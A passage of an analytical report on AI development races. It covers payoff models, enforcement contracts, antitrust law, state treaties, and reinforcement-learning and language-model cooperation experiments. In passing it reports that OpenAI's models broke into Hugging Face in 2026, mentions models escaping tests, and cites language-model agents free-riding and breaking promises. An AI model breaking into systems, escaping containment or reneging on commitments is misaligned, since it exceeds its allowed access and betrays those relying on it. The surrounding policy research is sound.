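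Suppose L is zero and the developers in the worked race game agree that any developer that goes Fast pays the other t. If both go Fast, the payments cancel. If only one goes Fast, it expects 63 − t and its Careful rival expects 10 + t. Mutual care is stable if t is above 13, and Careful is dominant if t is above 25. If t is 30, for example, a developer gains 17 by being Careful against a Careful rival and 5 against a Fast one.

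Without a contract, both developers go Fast and expect 35 each. A contract raises this to 50 each, before any fee for signing. The proposer can charge its rival a fee of just under 15, which gives the proposer almost 65 and leaves the rival slightly more than 35, so the rival still gains by accepting.

This division looks unfair, but signing payments also allow unequal developers to reach a deal. Suppose one developer would win 80% of the time if both went Fast, but only half the time if both were Careful. It expects 56 from racing and 50 from mutual care, so it would refuse a deal that only required both to be Careful. Its rival expects 14 from racing and 50 from mutual care. If the rival pays it 20 on signing, the stronger developer expects 70 and the rival 30, so both do better than in the race.

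The contract is harder to write if some breaches go unnoticed or some offenders can't be made to pay. The table shows how large the payment must be to make Careful the dominant strategy.

| Who can be made to pay | Every breach detected | One breach in four detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any Fast developer | 25 | 100 |
| Only a Fast developer that wins safely | 40 | 159 |
| Any Fast developer except one that wins safely | 68 | 270 |

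In the second row, the payment has to come out of the prize, so it can't exceed 100. The contract then works only if inspectors detect at least 40% of breaches. In the third row, the offender has either lost the race or caused a disaster, and may have nothing left to pay with.

A deposit solves the problem of collecting the penalty. Before the race, each developer could place a little over 25 with a neutral party and lose the deposit if it went Fast. But if going Fast were detected only one time in four, the deposit would have to exceed 100, the value of the prize, and developers in a race need their money for chips and staff.

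False accusations also have different effects under a contract than under a fine. When inspectors wrongly blame a Careful developer, its payment goes to the other party, so two Careful developers break even on average. But each profits when the other is wrongly blamed. With a payment of 100, a developer that could raise the chance of a false finding against its rival by ten percentage points would gain an expected 10.

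### What AI companies offered in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company also said a credible pause would need to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. The offer relied on voluntary agreement and verification, but it set no penalty for a breach.

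The next month, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories cited strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called a classic prisoner's dilemma. The statement suggests that many people in the industry would welcome an enforceable agreement but thought the means of enforcing one did not exist.

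In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that would include authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Such agreement among competitors was striking, but it covered only the general direction. They had not settled how much to slow down, how to recognise a breach or what the penalty for one would be.

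The accord that technology leaders signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September is more detailed, with four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) based its description on the event, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Developers consent to the accord, but it includes no payments, so it does not change a developer's greed or fear unless breaking a promise damages its reputation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

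Some companies have slowed down without an agreement. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in November that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026)). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are evidence that a developer can sometimes slow down alone despite competition.

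They also show the limits of what a company will do alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. Competition is the obvious explanation, since a company loses much less of its lead under a rule that binds everyone than under the same rule adopted alone. But a company might also choose a shorter wait for other reasons, such as testing the procedure first.

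AI development races also have more than one proposer. Anthropic's plan begins with evaluators and waiting periods, OpenAI has proposed limits on measured capability, and the White House has its own accord. Each company has a reason to prefer a limit that constrains its rivals more than itself, though no direct evidence shows that either chose its proposal for that reason. A government could put a single proposal to all the companies, which would come closer to the theorem's conditions.

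### Limits that developers can evade

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November is the most specific attempt to define a breach. He suggested that developers agree on capability limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model, after pretraining on a vast amount of text, predicts the next fragment of text. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time they began solving open mathematical problems.

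A single number has advantages over a promise to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. But publishing such figures before anyone has committed to a limit carries the risk that Armstrong and colleagues identified with their model.

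Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning after pretraining, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Developers can also change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

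*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces figures for four OpenAI models from Kaplan's article. The figures show how much a model's loss can fail to capture. The last column is Anthropic's own index of capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks only third in capability. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of changes made after pretraining. A developer that had promised not to go below a certain loss could make the same kind of improvement without changing the loss its rivals were monitoring. The theorem rules out this situation by requiring that deviations be detectable.

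Rivals would also find it hard to check the number itself. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so rivals can compare how fast their losses fall but not how high they are. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays on limits names an outside verifier.

An imperfect limit might still be useful. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models at constant perplexity gain capability at about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so neatly, because companies bound by a limit would put much more effort into the methods it still allowed.

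The worked race game gives a rough idea of what halving the advantage could achieve. Suppose an enforced limit on loss reduces a lone Fast developer's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7, and the risk of disaster if it wins stays at 0.3. With L at zero, the Fast developer expects 49 against a Careful rival, just under the 50 from mutual care, and the rival expects 30. Greed falls from 13 to −1 and fear from 25 to 5. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, though a developer still has to be at least 83% confident that its rival will be Careful before Careful is its own better choice. So a limit that developers can partly evade could make cooperation much easier, provided someone enforces the part they can't evade.

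Embedded evaluators might make more breaches detectable. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and compares them to the supervisors inside some banks. If they raised the detection rate in the worked game from 25% to 80%, the payment needed to make Careful dominant would fall from 100 to about 31. They could also track several measurements at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power between uses.

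Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. But companies invite these evaluators and could dismiss them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution described such audits as voluntary and controlled by the company until the commitments become firm and public (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Evaluators who depend on the company's permission are least reliable when it has a lot to hide, so a contract or law would have to guarantee their access and protect those who report a breach.

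### The case for and against an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law may prevent American developers from signing an effective contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause as illegal per se because developers would be agreeing not to build or release products.

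Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies its rivals, which then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company makes its own decision, higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if they sign with one another. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defecting make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence that the companies had an agreement.

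Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They allege that the September statements amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. Amodei had said some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, while Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead.

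Whether or not the lawsuit succeeds, the prospect of such cases can deter developers from signing a contract. In the worked race game, each developer expects a payoff 15 higher from mutual care than from mutual racing. A one-in-five chance of paying damages of 75 would cancel that gain. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so damages on that scale are possible. Courts also usually refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a developer could break one without having to make the promised payment.

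An exemption could remove both problems. Supporters can also argue that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition benefits the public, while a race may cause a catastrophe that harms people who never bought the product. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action can discourage useful cooperation, such as joint testing and accident reporting. He proposes legal protection for defined kinds of safety work rather than a general exemption.

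Opponents point out that competitors often claim a public benefit when they agree to compete less. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown could preserve a leader's position even if the leader's concern about safety was sincere.

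The theorem supports the opponents on one point, because it shows that the players will reach the outcome with the highest total reward for themselves, and customers and the wider public are not players. If speed raised the prize enough for both developers to prefer racing, an efficient contract would keep the race going. In other cases, the most profitable contract might slow improvements that customers wanted and do nothing for safety. An exemption that lets companies agree on anything is therefore a poor way to protect customers and the public.

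Even the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Felstead considers a statute that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A statute could also bind companies that would have refused to sign an agreement, and provide enforcement, which an exemption leaves to the companies. Until Congress passes such a law, the best case is for a narrow exemption or official guidance that covers testing, accident reports and shared measurements, with public terms and government supervision. An agreement on the pace of development needs stronger safeguards, because the companies' interests are most likely to differ from the public's on that issue.

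Even a narrow antitrust exemption would face opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors, and this might at least settle how they would treat joint safety work.

### Agreements between states

No court can order the United States or China to make a payment, so an agreement between them has to rely mostly on each side's ability to respond. In the worked game, suppose both states agree to be Careful, and that if one goes Fast, the other notices with probability d in time to go Fast too. The offender then expects

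63 × (1 − d) + 35 × d = 63 − 28d.

This is less than 50 if d is above about 46%, so mutual care can then be stable without any payment. But at d = 50%, a state that expects the other to cheat still does 12.5 better by going Fast from the start.

Huamani and Chan summarise Amodei's ranking of possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks states could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still, and a slowdown or pause in development as a whole hardest of all. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while preserving each side's deterrent, and argues that a moderate slowdown would give up little strategic advantage.

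An agreement to slow down is plausible if both sides comply, since neither falls behind. But a state that cheats can gain a lead while the other slows down. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the agreed pace is half the top speed and a breach goes unnoticed for six months, the cheating state gains a lead of three months' progress at full speed. That lead might be large if AI is improving itself.

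Missiles and silos are also easier to count than training runs. Large runs do leave traces, because they need many specialised chips, and big data centres are hard to hide. An agreement could limit the computing power used in a single run and require each state to declare its chips and admit inspectors. But inspectors could not tell just by seeing a data centre whether its chips were training a model or serving customers, so they would need reliable records of each run. Smuggled chips might also never appear in the declarations.

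A limit on computing power could also miss dangerous models. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently, not from using more of it. As methods became more efficient, developers could build more capable models under any fixed cap, so states would have to keep lowering it or combine it with tests of what models can do. Testing shows more accurately how dangerous a model is, but it requires a state to let foreigners examine some of its most valuable technology.

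Some steps towards an agreement require much less of states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it relies on each state to report honestly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement. Domestic inspectors could develop methods that a treaty might later use, though the country that regulates first would put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone.

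Any agreement also has to deal with states and companies that stay outside it. In Christoffersen and colleagues' games, one veto cancels the contract, so an agent can't refuse to sign and then take advantage of those who did. A state that rejects a treaty can do exactly that. Suppose a third developer joins the worked game with L at zero, goes Fast while two signatories stay Careful, and still wins 90% of the time. The signatories would expect 10 between them, compared with about 47 if all three went Fast with equal chances of winning. Both would want to cancel their contract, so no payment from one to the other could keep it in place.

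A clause that suspends the agreement when an outsider races would protect the signatories, but it would also give them an excuse to leave. They would also need to know what the outsider was doing. An agreement might instead cover only the few states that could build the most advanced systems, and those states could use their control over chips to slow everyone else. That works as long as outsiders depend on the signatories' chips. Once an outsider can make enough of its own, the signatories have to bring it into the agreement, and it can demand a larger share of the gains because its refusal could undo the arrangement.

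## What repeated training supplies and what survives without it

Christoffersen and colleagues' agents practised under many randomly chosen contracts before they learned which ones to sign. AI developers will have no such practice, and a similar objection applies to using simulation results in general to predict development races. Simulated agents learn to cooperate by living through many collapses. A race may allow no second attempt after a disaster, in which case the cooperation that agents learn in simulation can't arise.

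### Learning from collapse

It is largely true that simulated agents learn by trial and error. Perolat and colleagues stress its importance, and their agents went through hundreds of poor harvests before the orchard recovered. Agents may need an enormous amount of practice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a billion steps in each of 21 games, or about a million episodes per game at 1,000 steps an episode.

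But agents don't learn to cooperate from collapses alone. Selfish learners in Harvest and Cleanup go through many collapses and usually keep failing, because each agent still earns more reward by defecting. Cooperation appears when researchers change the incentives, for example by adding guilt or a contract, and the agents learn through training that cooperating now earns them more.

People can often discover that by reading. A company that signs a contract, for example, can work out what a breach would cost without committing one. The objection is therefore weaker against fines and contracts, which an institution can design in advance, than against cooperation that depends on habits the players form together, such as the norms that agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' work learned from one another's punishments.

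Developers would also learn poorly from trial and error if they could repeat the race only a few times. In the worked game at L = 1,000, a developer that goes Fast against a Careful rival loses 207 on average. But it wins safely 63% of the time, so a single attempt would probably reward it for racing. It would need ten such races to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

### Accidents short of disaster

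Developers in a race get no second attempt after a catastrophe that kills everyone or puts one of them permanently in control. Most accidents are much smaller. For example, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company, its rivals and their regulators could all still change their behavior.

An accident of this kind can change how developers see the game. If both have an L of 100 and believe a Fast winner causes disaster with probability 0.1, greed is 22 and they think they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If accidents convince them that the probability is 0.3, greed falls to −14 and they think they are in a Stag Hunt. This change doesn't require either developer to live through a catastrophe, but each still has to trust the other to be Careful.

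Developers may also draw the opposite lesson and conclude, after surviving several accidents, that their safeguards are good enough. Small accidents may differ in kind from large ones. When a model escapes from a test, developers learn that their containment is weak, but they learn little about what a far more capable model would do after escaping. And if a company hides an accident, its rivals learn nothing from it.

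OpenAI paused training of its top models in September, two months after it disclosed the break-in. The timing fits the idea that developers learn from accidents, but it doesn't show that the break-in caused the pause.

### Unfamiliar partners

Training may not prepare agents for new conditions, such as the arrival of a new competitor. Melting Pot, a collection of games by Leibo and colleagues, tests this by separating training from testing.

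1. Agents train together in a game such as Cleanup.
2. They stop learning and play the same game with strangers, which the researchers trained separately to behave in particular ways. One stranger in Cleanup, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning.
3. In some tests the trained agents outnumber the strangers, and in others the strangers outnumber them. A further test fills the game with copies of one trained agent, to find out what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

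Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with agents that shared their rewards during training. In a Stag Hunt, two types of reward-sharing agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but with strangers they scored closer to random play. These agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in Cleanup, only reward-sharing agents did significantly better than random play. The researchers conclude that agents need to be able to switch between selfish and cooperative behaviour as the situation requires.

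Groups of specialists had a different weakness. In one game about chemical reactions, some agents did well in training by relying on others to do particular jobs, but failed when every player was a copy of the same specialist. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes an expanded version of the tests, warns that agents that overfit to their training partners in this way can be very brittle.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 that invited researchers to improve on earlier methods and attracted more than 100 teams. In the final round, agents from 23 teams played four games in 51 scenarios that their designers had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier method.

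The winning entry used no learning. Its designers wrote separate rules for each game, including a way to tell teammates from strangers. High scores often came with low returns for the strangers. In one episode, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory peacefully between themselves. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation.

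These results give two reasons for caution about a race. Developers that cooperate only because their partners have always been reliable may be easy for a newcomer to exploit. A group can also cooperate well internally while harming everyone outside it, as opponents of an antitrust exemption fear.

### Language models that enter untrained

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest for language-model agents that the organisers of Melting Pot ran as a follow-up. Language models test the objection differently because they can read a game's rules and reason about the consequences without first playing it many times.

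*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource and can talk to one another. All but the most powerful models of the time exhausted the resource, and even the best model's survival rate was below 54%. The agents had to communicate to sustain the resource.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that the agents may have failed to foresee the long-term effects of their actions. Researchers therefore tried telling each agent in its instructions that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Harvest agents can get such information only from experience.

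But foresight is not enough to make an agent cooperate if it foresees that it will earn more by free-riding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven agents in a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. In one group, members could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away; the other group allowed neither. Each agent then decided how much to contribute to its group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed.

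The table shows results for some of the models and for people in an earlier experiment. Both o1-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
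| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

One o1-mini agent explained that, in the group without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff." This is correct, so the agent free-rode because it understood the game. Not all reasoning models behaved alike, since the medium o3-mini agents never free-rode this way and always chose the group with sanctions. The experiment used models from early 2025 and ran each at most five times.

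The people and the models kept cooperation going in different ways. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A group that relies on rewards may have little defence against a member that takes the rewards and doesn't contribute.

Later models still have this problem. The teams in *OpenSocialJax*, which included models from late 2026, all exhausted their orchard. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models readily break public promises when doing so benefits them. One of its games is a fishery played only once. Each player takes up to five fish, and if the catch averages more than three per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

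Repeated experience can even spread selfishness. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for selfish users and for users who cared about the group. They then simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly.

The rules of their commons game suggest why group size matters. A restrained player takes half of its share of the stock, and a greedy one takes its whole share. If everyone is greedy in the same round, the stock is permanently depleted. Starting from a full stock, one greedy player in a group of four reduces the next round's stock by about 16%, but one in a group of 64 reduces it by less than 1%. A race between two or three developers is closer to the small group, where each player has more reason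 to worry about the effect of its own actions.

Some models have the opposite fault and cooperate regardless of the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment in which contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared eleven models with people in a repeated public-goods game, where human contributions usually decline. Only one model's contributions declined, while seven models contributed more at the end than at the start and three contributed the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model either cooperated far more than people did or never cooperated.

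Language models are therefore unreliable substitutes for people when testing whether a mechanism would work. Experiments with people provide better evidence, and two large ones used mechanisms developed through reinforcement learning.

### An allocation rule tried on people

The objection assumes that the players themselves must learn by trial and error. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead trained an institution in simulation before the players interacted with it.

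In their game, four people depended on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager divided units from the pool among the players, who chose how much to return and how much to keep as earnings. Whatever they returned grew by 40%. The pool could never exceed 200 units and could not recover if it fell to zero.

If all four players kept 29% of every offer, the pool would last indefinitely. But a player who returned one unit added 1.4 to the pool and got back only 0.35 if the manager then divided it equally, so each player had a reason to keep more.

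The researchers began with a family of simple rules. If R is the size of the pool, player i's offer is

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's last return / everyone's last returns).

With w = 1, everyone gets an equal share, so free riders do as well as anyone else. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what players returned, and a player who returns nothing even once never receives anything again. The researchers then developed a more flexible rule in three steps.

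1. They collected 537 games in which people played under simple rules or early versions of the learned manager.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these players.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train a manager that maximised the imitation players' total earnings.

In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, 40 under each rule. A game lasted up to 40 rounds, but the players didn't know this.

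| Manager's rule | Pool lasted to the end | Pool lasted with all four still active | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Groups under the learned manager earned about 150% more than groups under the next best rule, proportional sharing. Proportional sharing often preserved the pool by leaving only one player. Similarly, in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the only agent with a beam preserved its own territory.

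These results are strong evidence that players can cooperate without first living through collapses. Each group played only one game, and many sustained the pool from the start. They did get feedback every round, however, and about a third of the groups under the learned manager still emptied the pool, which would be an alarming failure rate if an empty pool stood for a catastrophe.

The learned manager was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a larger offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues approximated this behaviour with a rule simple enough to explain, w = (R/200)²², where R is the pool size and w is the weight on equal sharing. Shares are equal when the pool is full at 200 units, but the weight falls to about 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180.

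In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, earnings did not differ significantly between the simple rule and the learned manager, and the simple rule produced less inequality. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, players earned somewhat more under a retrained manager, but the simple rule again produced less inequality. Players thought the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it again. This is encouraging for any institution that needs developers' consent, since a company is unlikely to accept a rule that nobody can explain.

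The last experiment tested the effect of repetition directly by having another 80 groups play three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained manager, whose rule made cooperation worthwhile. They fell under proportional sharing, even though the researchers had told those players how to sustain the pool.

### A planner that recommends partners

Koster and colleagues' manager controlled everything the players received. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) gave a planner much less power. Sixteen people were placed in a network, each linked to some of the others. In each round, a player could pay 0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.10, or pay nothing. The planner then recommended links to add or remove, and the players could refuse.

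The planner learned from up to 50 million rounds with simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to human data. In the main experiment, 768 people in 48 groups played 15 rounds for real money. About 69.5% cooperated in the first round.

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
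| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The learned planner nearly always recommended linking cooperators to each other and removing links between defectors. It moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators instead of isolating them, and it protected cooperators more towards the end.

McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple planner that followed the same pattern, and it worked about as well with another 224 people. The learned planner's networks also had many links, so the researchers tested whether the links alone explained its success. They tested 400 people in 25 groups, using two planners that created many links without regard to who cooperated. Cooperation fell under both.

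Defectors under the learned planner never earned less on average than cooperators, so money can't fully explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a preference for fairness and a tendency to conform played a part. These motives may be much weaker in a company that answers to its shareholders, which is the main reason to doubt that the method would work on companies. A race between two developers also has no network to rearrange, because they compete whether or not anyone links them.

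### From volunteers to developers

Both experiments paid volunteers small sums for less than an hour's play. Koster and colleagues' participants earned about £15 an hour, and McKee and colleagues' earned an average of $11.79 in total. Nobody risked a business or a country's security, and no outsiders could be harmed. The players also made their own decisions, whereas a developer's conduct depends on executives, investors and staff who may want different things. Koster and colleagues warn that success in a stylised game doesn't guarantee success in a more complex setting.

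The closest counterpart to their manager would be a public body that gave developers computing power based on their safety records. It would have to measure safety work as accurately as the manager measured returns, and developers with enough chips of their own could ignore it. No such body exists for rival states, which each control their own resources. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a planner for networks in which every player has its own local pool, but only in simulation.

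The manager's leniency also suits a long game better than a race. A player who missed five rounds out of 40 could return and earn more, but a developer that lost access to computing power for a few months might never catch up. One that regained access too early might use it to win the race.

The data would be the hardest thing to reproduce. Koster and colleagues could train their manager in simulation because they had records of hundreds of games between real people, including many that collapsed. Nobody has comparable records of AI races. Designers could study smaller accidents and how companies have responded to past regulation, but these may be poor guides to what a developer would do when it was close to winning. If the designers' model of the developers were wrong, they might not find out until the race was under way.

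## Incentives and commitments tested inside race games

Researchers have also tested some of the mechanisms directly, inside simple race games. Much of this work uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a large population meet in pairs, and strategies that earn more spread because other players copy them. If one player earns f₁ on average and another earns f₂, the first switches to the other's strategy with probability

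1 / (1 + exp(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

where β controls how strongly success attracts imitators. With β = 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more about 73% of the time, and someone who earns 10 less about 27% of the time. Players also switch at random now and then, so no strategy disappears for good. Researchers then calculate how much of the time the population spends with each strategy.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

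In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a race model that several later studies have reused. Two teams race to complete W development steps. In each round, a safe team pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances s steps (s > 1). The teams also divide a small benefit b each round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B. A team that has been unsafe throughout then suffers a disaster with probability p and loses everything it has earned, but its rival loses nothing.

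In the main example, s is 1.5, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. The prize outweighs everything else, so it largely determines a team's average payoff per round.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 150 × (1 − p) | 75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But safety spreads through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Above that level, safety is the better choice even for a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

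| Risk of disaster | Better for the two teams | What spreads | Effect of restraining unsafe teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

Greed disappears at a risk of 67%, because a lone unsafe team earns no more than it would by being safe. Between 67% and 78%, fear alone keeps the population unsafe.

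The low-risk zone, where regulation does harm, depends heavily on how the model treats time. Two unsafe teams finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so averaging payoffs over rounds makes the same prize count 1.5 times as much for them. That is reasonable if a team that finishes early can start another equally valuable race. If developers care about their total payoff instead, two safe teams get 5,100 each and two unsafe teams get 5,133 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk. Safety is then better for both at any risk above about 0.7%, and regulation helps between that level and about 66%. In the worked race game, speed also has no value to the two developers jointly, so there is no zone in which racing is good for them.

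Copying a rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, does not help in this race. A team that starts safe is half a step behind an unsafe rival after one round, and it never catches up, even if it then becomes unsafe too. More competitors make matters worse, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With several teams, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which safety spreads by itself.

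Han and colleagues also model inspections that catch unsafe teams with some probability each round. A team that is caught loses that round's benefit of at most 4. This loss is too small to deter teams from pursuing a prize worth 150 a round, but it matters a great deal in races so long that the benefits earned each round are worth more than the prize. In these long races without inspections, teams that copy their rival's last move can keep the population safe at risks between about 25% and 50%, even though everyone would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

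That advice depends on the assumed cost of safety work, which takes up half of a safe team's share of the benefit. If the cost were 0.2 instead of 1, two safe teams would earn more than two unsafe ones whenever the risk exceeded 10%, rather than 50%. The model also counts only the teams' own payoffs, not anyone else's. In short races, the zones stay the same when the teams share the damage from a disaster.

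### Slowing unsafe rivals and helping safe ones

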